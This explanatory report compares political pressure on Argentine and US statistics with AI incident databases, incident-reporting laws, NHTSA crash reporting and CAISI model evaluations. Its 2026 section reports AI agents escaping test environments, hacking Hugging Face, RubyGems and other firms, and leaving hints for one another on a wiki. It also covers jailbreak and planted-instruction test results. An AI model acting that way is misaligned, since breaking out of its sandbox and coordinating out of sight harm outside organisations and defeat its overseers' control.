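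However, about 61 percent of the sample had some higher qualification, compared with 16 percent of the population, and only 24 percent had voted for President Cristina Kirchner, who had won 54 percent of the vote. Reweighting the answers to match the population gave similar results, but it cannot fully correct for differences between people who join online panels and those who don't.

A separate household survey supports the same conclusion. After the government took over the index in 2007, people's inflation expectations moved away from the official rate and followed unofficial rates instead.

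#### When false figures do mislead

Argentines had unusually good reasons and opportunities to correct the official inflation rate. Inflation of 15 to 30 percent affected every rent contract and wage negotiation, staff at the statistics office protested publicly, and newspapers printed rival estimates. Nagel cites a study of Ecuador, where a software error distorted the official inflation rate for several months and substantially changed what people expected. Ecuadorians had no particular reason to distrust the figure. False figures can therefore mislead the public, especially when nobody has exposed them.

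Correcting the average also does not remove all the harm. If people are unsure how large the bias is, they remain less certain about inflation than they would be with an honest index. Nagel cites Andres Drenik and Diego Perez's finding that price dispersion in Argentina rose by 13 percent after the manipulation began, which would make it harder for buyers and sellers to tell whether a price is reasonable.

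Distrust can also make people less accurate when the official figures are sound. In a US survey that Cavallo and colleagues describe, the 32 percent of respondents who distrusted official inflation statistics expected inflation of 6.4 percent on average, while the rest expected 4.2 percent. This gap could arise if distrustful people adjust for a bias that does not exist, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

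### Argentina's bondholders

Payments on inflation-linked bonds rise with the consumer price index, so understating the index reduces what the government owes investors. Nagel puts Argentina's inflation-linked debt at about $50 billion when the manipulation began. Understating annual inflation by 10 percentage points would then reduce the growth of the principal by about $5 billion a year.

Bond prices soon reflected the bias. Investors normally read the yield on an inflation-linked bond as the return after inflation. With a false index, the quoted yield becomes

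quoted yield = true return after inflation + true inflation − published inflation

If investors expect published inflation to be 10 percentage points too low, they will pay less for an inflation-linked bond, and its quoted yield will rise by about 10 points. In Argentina, the yield on such bonds rose from about 5 percent in 2007 to nearly 15 percent in 2008. A further jump in late 2008 coincided with the nationalisation of private pensions, so it probably reflected fears about something other than the inflation figures.

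Researchers disagree about whether the government benefited. Nagel argues that the manipulation may have been highly effective financially because it transferred wealth from bondholders to the state. Cavallo and colleagues reply in effect that the government's own pension funds held most of the debt, and that the state paid much higher interest on new borrowing. They also link the manipulation to falling bank deposits and money leaving the country.

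The damage went beyond bonds tied to the index. *Information Frictions, Reputation, and Sovereign Spreads* (Morelli and Moretti, 2023) found that Argentina's misreporting of inflation from 2007 to 2012 significantly raised the premium investors demanded to hold its government debt. In the paper's model, investors cannot directly observe what kind of government they are lending to, so they use its other conduct to judge whether it will repay. A lie about inflation can therefore make all of the government's borrowing more expensive. The size of the effect is harder to establish, since Argentina was in conflict with creditors for other reasons too.

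#### The London judgment on GDP-linked securities

Argentina had also issued securities linked to economic growth when it restructured its debt in 2005 and 2010. They paid out only if the level and growth of GDP met certain conditions, as Fountain Court's *Commercial Court decides EUR 1.33 billion Argentina sovereign debt claim* (2023) explains. In 2014 Argentina changed the base year of its GDP figures from 1993 and made no payment for 2013. Four hedge funds sued.

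Mr Justice Picken found for the funds in the High Court's *Palladian Partners v Argentina* (2023). The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024, leaving a €1.33 billion award in place, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024).

Both courts decided the case on the wording of the securities, not on any finding that Argentina had miscalculated GDP in bad faith, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *GDP coupon case*. The judgment is therefore not proof that Argentina falsified its GDP, but it does show that a change of method can be expensive when contracts depend on the old one.

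The court also ordered Argentina in June 2023 to publish GDP in 1993 prices for 2014 onwards, according to the funds' *Application Notice* (2026), which gives the holders a series to check payments against. In March 2026 the holders claimed further amounts for 2017, 2021 and 2022, and said that Argentina still owed about €1.6 billion on the original judgment, with interest accruing, according to PR Newswire's *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026). A judge in New York dismissed a separate suit in 2024 because the funds had not met the conditions for suing. Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026) reported that they renewed it in January 2026.

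### US inflation-linked bonds after the dismissal

Investors feared that something similar could happen in the US. Four days after McEntarfer's dismissal, Bloomberg Law's *A $2 Trillion Market Faces ‘Enormous Risk’ From US Data Distrust* (2025) reported warnings that inflation-linked Treasury bonds could be the first government debt to suffer if BLS became politicised. Payments on these bonds depend on the consumer price index, which BLS produces.

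Garrett Melson, a strategist at the investment firm Natixis, told S&P Global that doubts about the inflation index would raise yields on inflation-linked bonds and lower breakeven inflation, which is an ordinary bond's yield minus an inflation-linked bond's yield.

Neither happened to any notable degree. Later in August 2025, Sen and Mandl reported for Reuters that inflation-linked bonds had not moved meaningfully. The ten-year yield was 1.864 percent, only slightly higher than on 1 August. If investors had seen even a one-in-ten chance that BLS would understate inflation by 10 points a year, as Argentina did, they would have expected a bias of about one point a year, and the yield should have risen by roughly that much.

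Later prices are harder to interpret, but they don't fit the distrust pattern either. At a later auction of five-year inflation-linked bonds, the real yield was 1.367 percent, down from 1.702 percent in April 2025, and breakeven inflation was 2.58 percent, the highest at such an auction since October 2022. TipsWatch's *5-year TIPS auction gets a real yield of 1.367%* links the rise in breakeven inflation to events in the Middle East, and the Federal Reserve had also cut interest rates. These larger effects could hide a small effect of distrust.

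The bond market is also a limited test because Trump had attacked the jobs figures, while these bonds depend on consumer prices. Distrust of the jobs figures might instead weaken the market's response to each monthly report. Sen and Mandl describe how investors might rely more on private data or wait several months before drawing conclusions. Researchers could test this by comparing how far bond yields move after surprising jobs reports from before and after August 2025, though a year or so of reports would give few observations.

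### Polls of trust in US statistics

The best-timed polls come from the American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025). In each round, more than 1,100 adults said whether they tended to trust federal statistics. The June round took place five weeks before the dismissal and the August round three weeks after it.

| Adults who tend to trust federal statistics (%) | June 2025 | August 2025 | September 2025 |
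|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 55 | 52 |
| Democrats | 69 | 65 | 63 |
| Independents | 46 | 40 | 39 |
| Republicans | 47 | 53 | 46 |

*Source: American Statistical Association. Party groups include people who lean towards a party.*

Overall trust fell 5 points from June to September, but that could be chance, as could the change in each party. Republican trust was as high in September as in June, so there is no sign that Trump's accusation made his own supporters more suspicious.

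In the same survey, the share who agreed that federal statistics are generally accurate fell more clearly, but not immediately after the dismissal. It was 36 percent in late July, before the dismissal, 39 percent in late August, and 32 percent in September, when BLS announced a preliminary downward revision of 911,000 jobs. That revision may have mattered more to the public than the dismissal did. Trust that agencies protect people's privacy also fell, from 35 to 27 percent between June and September, and a dispute over jobs figures would not obviously cause that.

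A second pollster, SSRS (2026), found a larger decline over a longer period. The share of people who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 53 percent in June 2025 to 47 percent in March 2026, and among independents it fell from 47 to 39 percent. In March, trust did not differ meaningfully between Republicans (53 percent) and Democrats (50 percent). Belief that the statistics are accurate did not change significantly over the same months, so some of the lost trust may concern the government that publishes them.

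Party loyalty has a much stronger effect on general trust in government information. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent. The Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) reported that under President Biden, mistrust had grown among Republicans and declined among Democrats. Independents also became more mistrustful under Biden and have not shifted since.

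These swings are too large and too closely tied to elections to reflect changes in data quality. They also make a national average hard to interpret, because gains in one party can hide losses in the other. None of these polls asked people why they distrusted the figures, so someone who thinks BLS rigged numbers against Trump and someone who fears that Trump will rig them would give the same answer.

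### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

In Argentina, households in the 2012 experiment added about 10 points to official inflation, and bond yields had risen by about 10 points by 2008. Investors and households had different incentives and information, so the similar size of their corrections is strong evidence that the bias was widely understood.

The American evidence conflicts. Newspaper coverage of uncertainty surged within days, inflation-linked bonds barely moved, and polls showed a modest decline in trust that mostly came later. The newspaper index may have reacted to the drama of the dismissal, while investors concluded that career staff would keep producing honest figures. The dismissal may instead have harmed business decisions that inflation-linked bonds do not reflect. A loss of $19.3 billion, or 0.06 percent of GDP, would be too small to confirm from either bond prices or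 the published GDP figures.

The countries also differed in what people distrusted. Argentines could compare a false number with better ones and estimate the gap. Americans had no demonstrated error to correct, so the main effect may have been uncertainty about future figures. So it would be wrong to use Argentina's losses to predict losses from the US dismissal.

### How long distrust lasts

There is little direct evidence on how quickly people start believing official figures again. The Argentine experiment took place during the manipulation. Morelli and Moretti's study of the misreporting stops in 2012, but the government did not disown the false index until after the 2015 election.

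The learning model gives some idea of what recovery would require. People revise their estimate of the bias partly by comparing official figures with independent ones. In a simplified version,

new believed bias = (1 − k) × old believed bias + k × (official rate − unofficial rate)

where k is the weight on the latest comparison. Suppose people believe the bias is −10 points, the office returns to honest figures that match the unofficial rate, and k is 0.2, an invented value. The believed bias shrinks to −8 points after one comparison, to about −5 after three and to about −1 after ten. If the office publishes comparable annual figures, recovery takes years even though every new figure is accurate.

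Without independent figures, people can only compare the official rate with what they already believe, so an honest report that inflation has fallen may look like another lie. Something similar may have happened in Argentina, where the unofficial inflation rate fell by 5 points between December 2012 and July 2013 while expectations rose by 1 point. People may instead have thought that the price controls behind the fall were temporary. But the 2012 experiment found that higher numbers moved beliefs more than lower ones, even when the source was unofficial. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that years of false figures may have made people suspicious of any low number, but they had no experiment from before 2007 to test this.

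A relapse can also undo the benefit of a good start. In January 2014 Argentina introduced a new price index whose monthly rates at first resembled the unofficial ones, but the two diverged again within a few months, so people were right to wait before trusting the new index.

US trust in federal statistics has recovered little so far. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* puts it at 48 to 51 percent between December 2025 and April 2026 and at 51 percent in September 2026. Its revised figure for June 2025 is 55 percent, slightly below the original estimate, and the difference between June 2025 and September 2026 could be due to chance. Trust has stayed roughly level for most of a year, and in that time nobody has shown that BLS altered a figure. In Argentina, the INDEC employee who said in February 2026 that it felt like 2007 again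 was speaking ten years after the government had disowned the false figures.

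## AI incident databases and mandatory incident reports

There is no regular official count of AI incidents comparable to the monthly jobs report. Two public databases draw mainly on news stories, while regulators in Europe and California receive reports from companies but do not publish most of the contents. Most of these systems are too new to have a history of political interference. The exception is a 2021 US order on reporting crashes that involve automated driving. The Trump administration loosened it in 2025.

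### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 to give AI developers a shared record of failures, like the one that helped make flying safe. Its editors collect reports, mostly news articles, and label each incident by hand. The database held more than 5,000 reports in January 2026, according to McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026).

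The database holds far fewer incidents than reports, because several articles often describe one event. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, a summary of Stanford University's annual report on AI, puts the number of incidents in 2025 at 362, up 55 percent from 2024. Some of the increase may reflect a higher reporting rate. Editors also keep adding incidents from past years, so the totals may differ from one download to the next, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns. These changes have no set schedule, unlike revisions to the jobs figures.

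The database's weakest point is its budget. The non-profit that runs it, the Responsible AI Collaborative, formed a partnership in 2024 with a research institute of the safety-testing organisation UL, according to the AI Incident Database's blog. McGregor still describes the budget as tight throughout. Hosting costs jumped in December 2025, after a month in which users transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times.

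McGregor doubts that philanthropists should pay to maintain the database and is looking for sponsors among companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. Sponsors get early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. These companies earn money from other firms' worries about AI, so they could benefit if the record looked alarming. There is no sign that a sponsor has influenced an entry, but a public body would attract suspicion if it sold its users a say in how it compiled the inflation rate.

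No government runs the database, so none can close it by dismissing its head. Anyone can download the complete data, so if the organisation running it ran out of money, the existing record would probably survive, but new incidents would go unrecorded.

### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger database that relies much less on human judgment. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards on 3 December 2026. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Software gathers news stories from a commercial service, Event Registry, and an AI model writes a summary of each event and an explanation of why it counts as an incident or a hazard.

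The total is a poor measure of harm because it includes hazards. Of the nine entries dated 2 December, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings or advice from public figures and agencies. One was about Elon Musk saying AI could drive humanity extinct, and another was about the Greek prime minister warning students about deepfakes. A government could raise the count by talking more about AI risk. The dates can also be misleading. An entry about Anthropic's use of pirated books is dated 2 December 2026, but it describes a settlement the company agreed to in 2025.

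The monitor is therefore more like the newspaper index of policy uncertainty than a count of accidents. The OECD calls it an automated monitor of media discourse, and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to be getting more attention. This is consistent with the 55 percent rise in the AI Incident Database, because AI news as a whole may have grown faster.

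Member governments fund the OECD and could drop the monitor from its work, though none is known to have tried. The OECD states that the monitor's information does not represent its official views or those of its members, so governments have less reason to dispute an entry. The monitor's figures are easier to change, because a new AI model or a small edit to its instructions could reclassify thousands of events. A reader might notice only by comparing saved copies of the site.

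### European reporting duties

In July 2025 China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also sets a broader reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or police use in investigations.

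Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. That authority must immediately notify the European Commission. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the provider at most 15 days to report after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone died, and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It does not require anyone to publish the report.

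Article 73 has little or nothing to cover so far, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The provisions of the Act that lawmakers had not postponed, apparently including Article 73, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the newsletter *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments published in July, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

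Preparations are also late. The European Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025 but published only a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It had still not issued the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the amended timetable, and only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which national authority would serve as the point of contact.

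The draft has gaps too. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that it assumes one AI system causes one event. Its example is German fuel sellers, whose pricing algorithms reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. Each system may have worked as designed, so no provider would have had an obvious failure to report.

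Article 55 has had more effect. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must do so "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office also receives incident reports about AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

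The public learns little from these reports. When journalists asked, the Commission confirmed that it had received particular reports, but there is no public register of them. The phrase "without undue delay" also sets no date after which outsiders can call a report late.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive kind. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law limits these to four kinds of event:

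- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

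The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can submit reports too, but the office has to review only those from developers, according to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

California's reporting system is weakest on public release. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state bodies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals, omitting anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train frontier models, so even an anonymised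 description might identify one, which gives the office a defensible reason to publish very little. The reporting portal at Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives no count of reports received, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on the same day. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and must report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A report must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act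 to Align More Closely with California*). California asks for the same four things, so a developer could probably send both states nearly the same text.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority, then the Commission | No publication required |
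| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident with a leading general-purpose model | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Occasional confirmation to journalists |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, from 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from the new office |

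In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order opposing state AI laws in general, days before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review. He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court and asked for a federal bill to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the reporting duties stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

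Both states can also accept federal standards in place of their own. New York's office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. California can designate a federal rule at least as strict as its own and let companies comply with that instead. The federal rule need not require companies to send reports to California. If companies switched to it, the state's yearly total of reports could drop to zero even if just as many incidents occurred.

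### The US order on automated-driving crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, runs the oldest of the mandatory systems. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving either automated driving systems, which do all the driving (as in robotaxis), or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises (as in Tesla's Autopilot).

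A crash qualifies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window prevents companies from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before it. The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or hit a pedestrian. Unlike the EU and California, NHTSA publishes individual reports as data files.

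NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) states that the agency requires incident reports under an existing power to demand information from manufacturers. NHTSA therefore needed no new law and could act quickly, but it can also change the order without a vote in Congress, and has done so three times.

#### Pressure before the 2025 amendment

In December 2024, Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the reporting requirement. Tesla disliked the requirement, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been a leading donor to Trump's campaign. Reuters counted 45 fatal crashes in the data up to mid-October 2024, 40 of which involved Teslas.

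Tesla had a reasonable complaint about how people read these numbers. It has many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they send it crash data automatically, so it learns of crashes that other manufacturers may never hear about. Its reporting rate is therefore probably higher than theirs. This is a good reason to collect more data from the other manufacturers or to publish miles driven, which the crash files leave out, but a weak argument for abolishing the reports.

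In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that NHTSA had also lost about 30 employees that February to cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk was then leading, and that many of them had worked in the office that oversees vehicle automation. Musk had a clear conflict of interest, but the department was cutting staff across the government, and the losses do not establish that anyone singled out this office to protect Tesla.

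#### What the amendment changed

NHTSA kept the order but loosened it, effective 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. A company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported. A crash involving a Level 2 driver-assistance system no longer has to be reported merely because a vehicle was towed. Operators of automated driving systems can leave out minor crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage.

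The regulator's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, argued that companies would spend less time on "unnecessary process while still advancing safety" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). This argument is partly sound, because duplicate reports make the data harder to use and a company with five days to investigate may send a more accurate first report. The Verge (2025) predicted that the changes would have a big impact on one company, Tesla. The removal of tow-away crashes is the strongest support for this view, because it applies to Level 2 systems and not to the robotaxis of Tesla's competitors.

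Dropping those crashes is a limited form of suppression. NHTSA announced the change almost two months ahead and published the new rules, so researchers knew which data would disappear. Companies must still report crashes that kill or seriously injure people.

#### Redactions

Companies can ask NHTSA to treat parts of a report as confidential business information, including the description of the crash, the version of the driving software, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. Tesla routinely did this, while some robotaxi operators let the public read their descriptions. A reader of Tesla's reports could often see that a crash had happened but not what the car had done. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing details, and in 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep them secret.

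The redactions began under President Biden, so they are poor evidence of pressure from the Trump administration. They also make the record less useful because, although anyone can still count the reports, only the regulator and the company can check whether one software version crashed more often than another.

#### Comparing crashes before and after

The amendment means that crash report counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. NHTSA publishes the later data in files that follow the new rules and archives the older files. As an example with invented numbers, say companies filed 1,000 Level 2 reports in the last year of the old rules, of which 250 were required only because a vehicle was towed and another 50 repeated a different company's report. If the same crashes happened the next year, companies would file 700 reports, and a careless reader would conclude that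 crashes had fallen by 30 percent.

Researchers can correct much of this problem by removing the crashes that would no longer qualify and comparing the rest, because the older files record injuries and airbag deployments. Minor robotaxi crashes are harder to match because the older files do not record the cost of the damage. Longer comparisons are also complicated by changes in May 2023, when NHTSA introduced a five-day deadline for reporting less serious crashes and revised its definition of when a system was "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

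The order could also lapse without an open decision to end it. It was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. That plan is some evidence that the administration did not want the data to disappear. In June 2026, NHTSA's data page still described the reporting duty in the present tense.

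### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

No federal order like NHTSA's covers AI models, and several incidents in 2026 showed how much the public depends on companies to disclose incidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic said some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. Commission officials said both developers had briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

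Other cases took longer to come out. In May, OpenAI's agents infiltrated RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, OpenAI confirmed its agents' role only in September and said they had used the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

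Outsiders uncovered another case. From 11 May to 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left results and hints for one another on a German wiki for software developers. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before they said anything publicly.

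#### Why the laws settled so little

The EU's threshold for a serious incident is so unclear that OpenAI had filed a formal report about the wiki but not about RubyGems when a Commission spokesperson spoke to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. On a plain reading, RubyGems was the more serious incident, because it had to stop accepting new users, while the wiki was mostly dormant. Hennis doubts that the law required the wiki report, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

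California's law probably required even less. Its provision on loss of control does not apply because none of these incidents is known to have injured anyone. A company might have had to report under the provision on deception, but only if the model had deceived its developer outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public would not know whether a company had filed a report.

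Even when reporting is mandatory, companies also cannot report incidents they have not noticed. OpenAI was unaware for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, according to a letter that seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House of Representatives sent to House leaders in September 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that they wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern" and asked for legislation. The House was about to go into recess until after the midterm elections.

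Their phrase is a fair description of American law, but less fair if it implies that companies disclose only what flatters them. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their own models had broken into other organisations. Some of this openness may not have been entirely voluntary, because both companies were already subject to the EU's reporting duty and the AI Office was days away from gaining the power to fine them.

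The AI Office used that power in October to request more information from both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, so the companies may contest any penalty.

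#### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Lawsuits give companies a strong reason to write down as little as possible. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a frank internal account of how an AI product hurt someone is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own data to a shared record, but writes that after eight years this has largely not happened.

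McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This might make products safer, but it would not add to the public record. The EU tries to reduce the fear of liability directly. Under the code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company dealing with the AI Office, but it does not bind an American jury.

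Governments face a political version of the same problem, because collecting evidence of harm exposes powerful companies to claims. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, where companies are already used to sharing information about flaws. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define types of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures. A voluntary system would give companies somewhere to send reports but would let them choose which incidents to report.

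### Pressure and vulnerability

| Record | Who could stop or weaken it | Weakest point | Evidence of political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Its funders | Budget | None known |
| OECD monitor | OECD member governments | Calculation | None known |
| EU, Article 73 | EU lawmakers | Definitions | Lawmakers openly postponed the high-risk rules |
| EU, Article 55 | The Commission, EU lawmakers | Definitions | None known |
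| California, SB 53 | State legislature, Congress, courts | Release | Federal order against state AI laws in general |
| New York, RAISE Act | State legislature, Congress, courts | Collection | The same federal order |
| NHTSA crash order | NHTSA and the Transportation Department | Definitions | Reported plan to scrap it; later loosened |

*The weakest points are judgments, using the seven stages at which pressure can affect a public record.*

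Most of this table describes vulnerability to political pressure. The EU postponed its high-risk rules by an ordinary public vote before the reporting system had produced any figures. It did so partly because technical standards were late and partly to reduce burdens on business. Trump's order threatens the state laws as a whole, and nothing suggests that he was trying to hide a particular incident. In September, the day before the date on the House members' letter, he called fears about AI a "hoax", but he was not attacking any record of incidents.

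NHTSA's order is the only case with evidence that people close to a president wanted to end a record that embarrassed a political ally's company. The transition team reportedly recommended abolishing the order, but NHTSA kept it, gave public reasons for loosening it and planned to make it permanent. NHTSA may have removed tow-away crashes because of Tesla's influence or because it sincerely thought they were not worth the paperwork. Internal drafts of the amendment, or records of Tesla's contacts with the Transportation Department, could help show which.

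## Case record: the US government's AI testing centre

The US government tests AI companies' models itself through CAISI, so it does not have to rely only on what the companies disclose. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with AI companies, but only two full reports on those companies' models are public, both from late 2024. According to unnamed sources, administration officials told CAISI in June to stop issuing public reports, although two reports on Chinese models came out in July. There is no published account of anyone altering a result.

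### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The companies gave the institute access to new models, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published two reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1, which were about to go on sale.

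Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. The next month President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In autumn 2026 the administration changed its name again, because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security among its duties. The centre has no basis in statute, so the administration can change its duties without a vote in Congress, though bills before Congress would give it a statutory basis.

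### The DeepSeek evaluations

CAISI published its first major report under its new name on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

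The gap was wider in the security tests. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that model were also about 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

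CAISI explained its method more fully in May 2026, when it evaluated a newer model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers nine benchmarks in five fields. To combine them, CAISI borrowed a technique from exam design, item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each task as a question:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results, giving each field equal weight. It puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time.

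CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of benchmarks. In mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

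CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is good protection against choosing tests that make a rival look bad. It also keeps PortBench private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. This makes the score harder to inflate, but outsiders cannot reproduce it.

#### Whether the reports served trade policy

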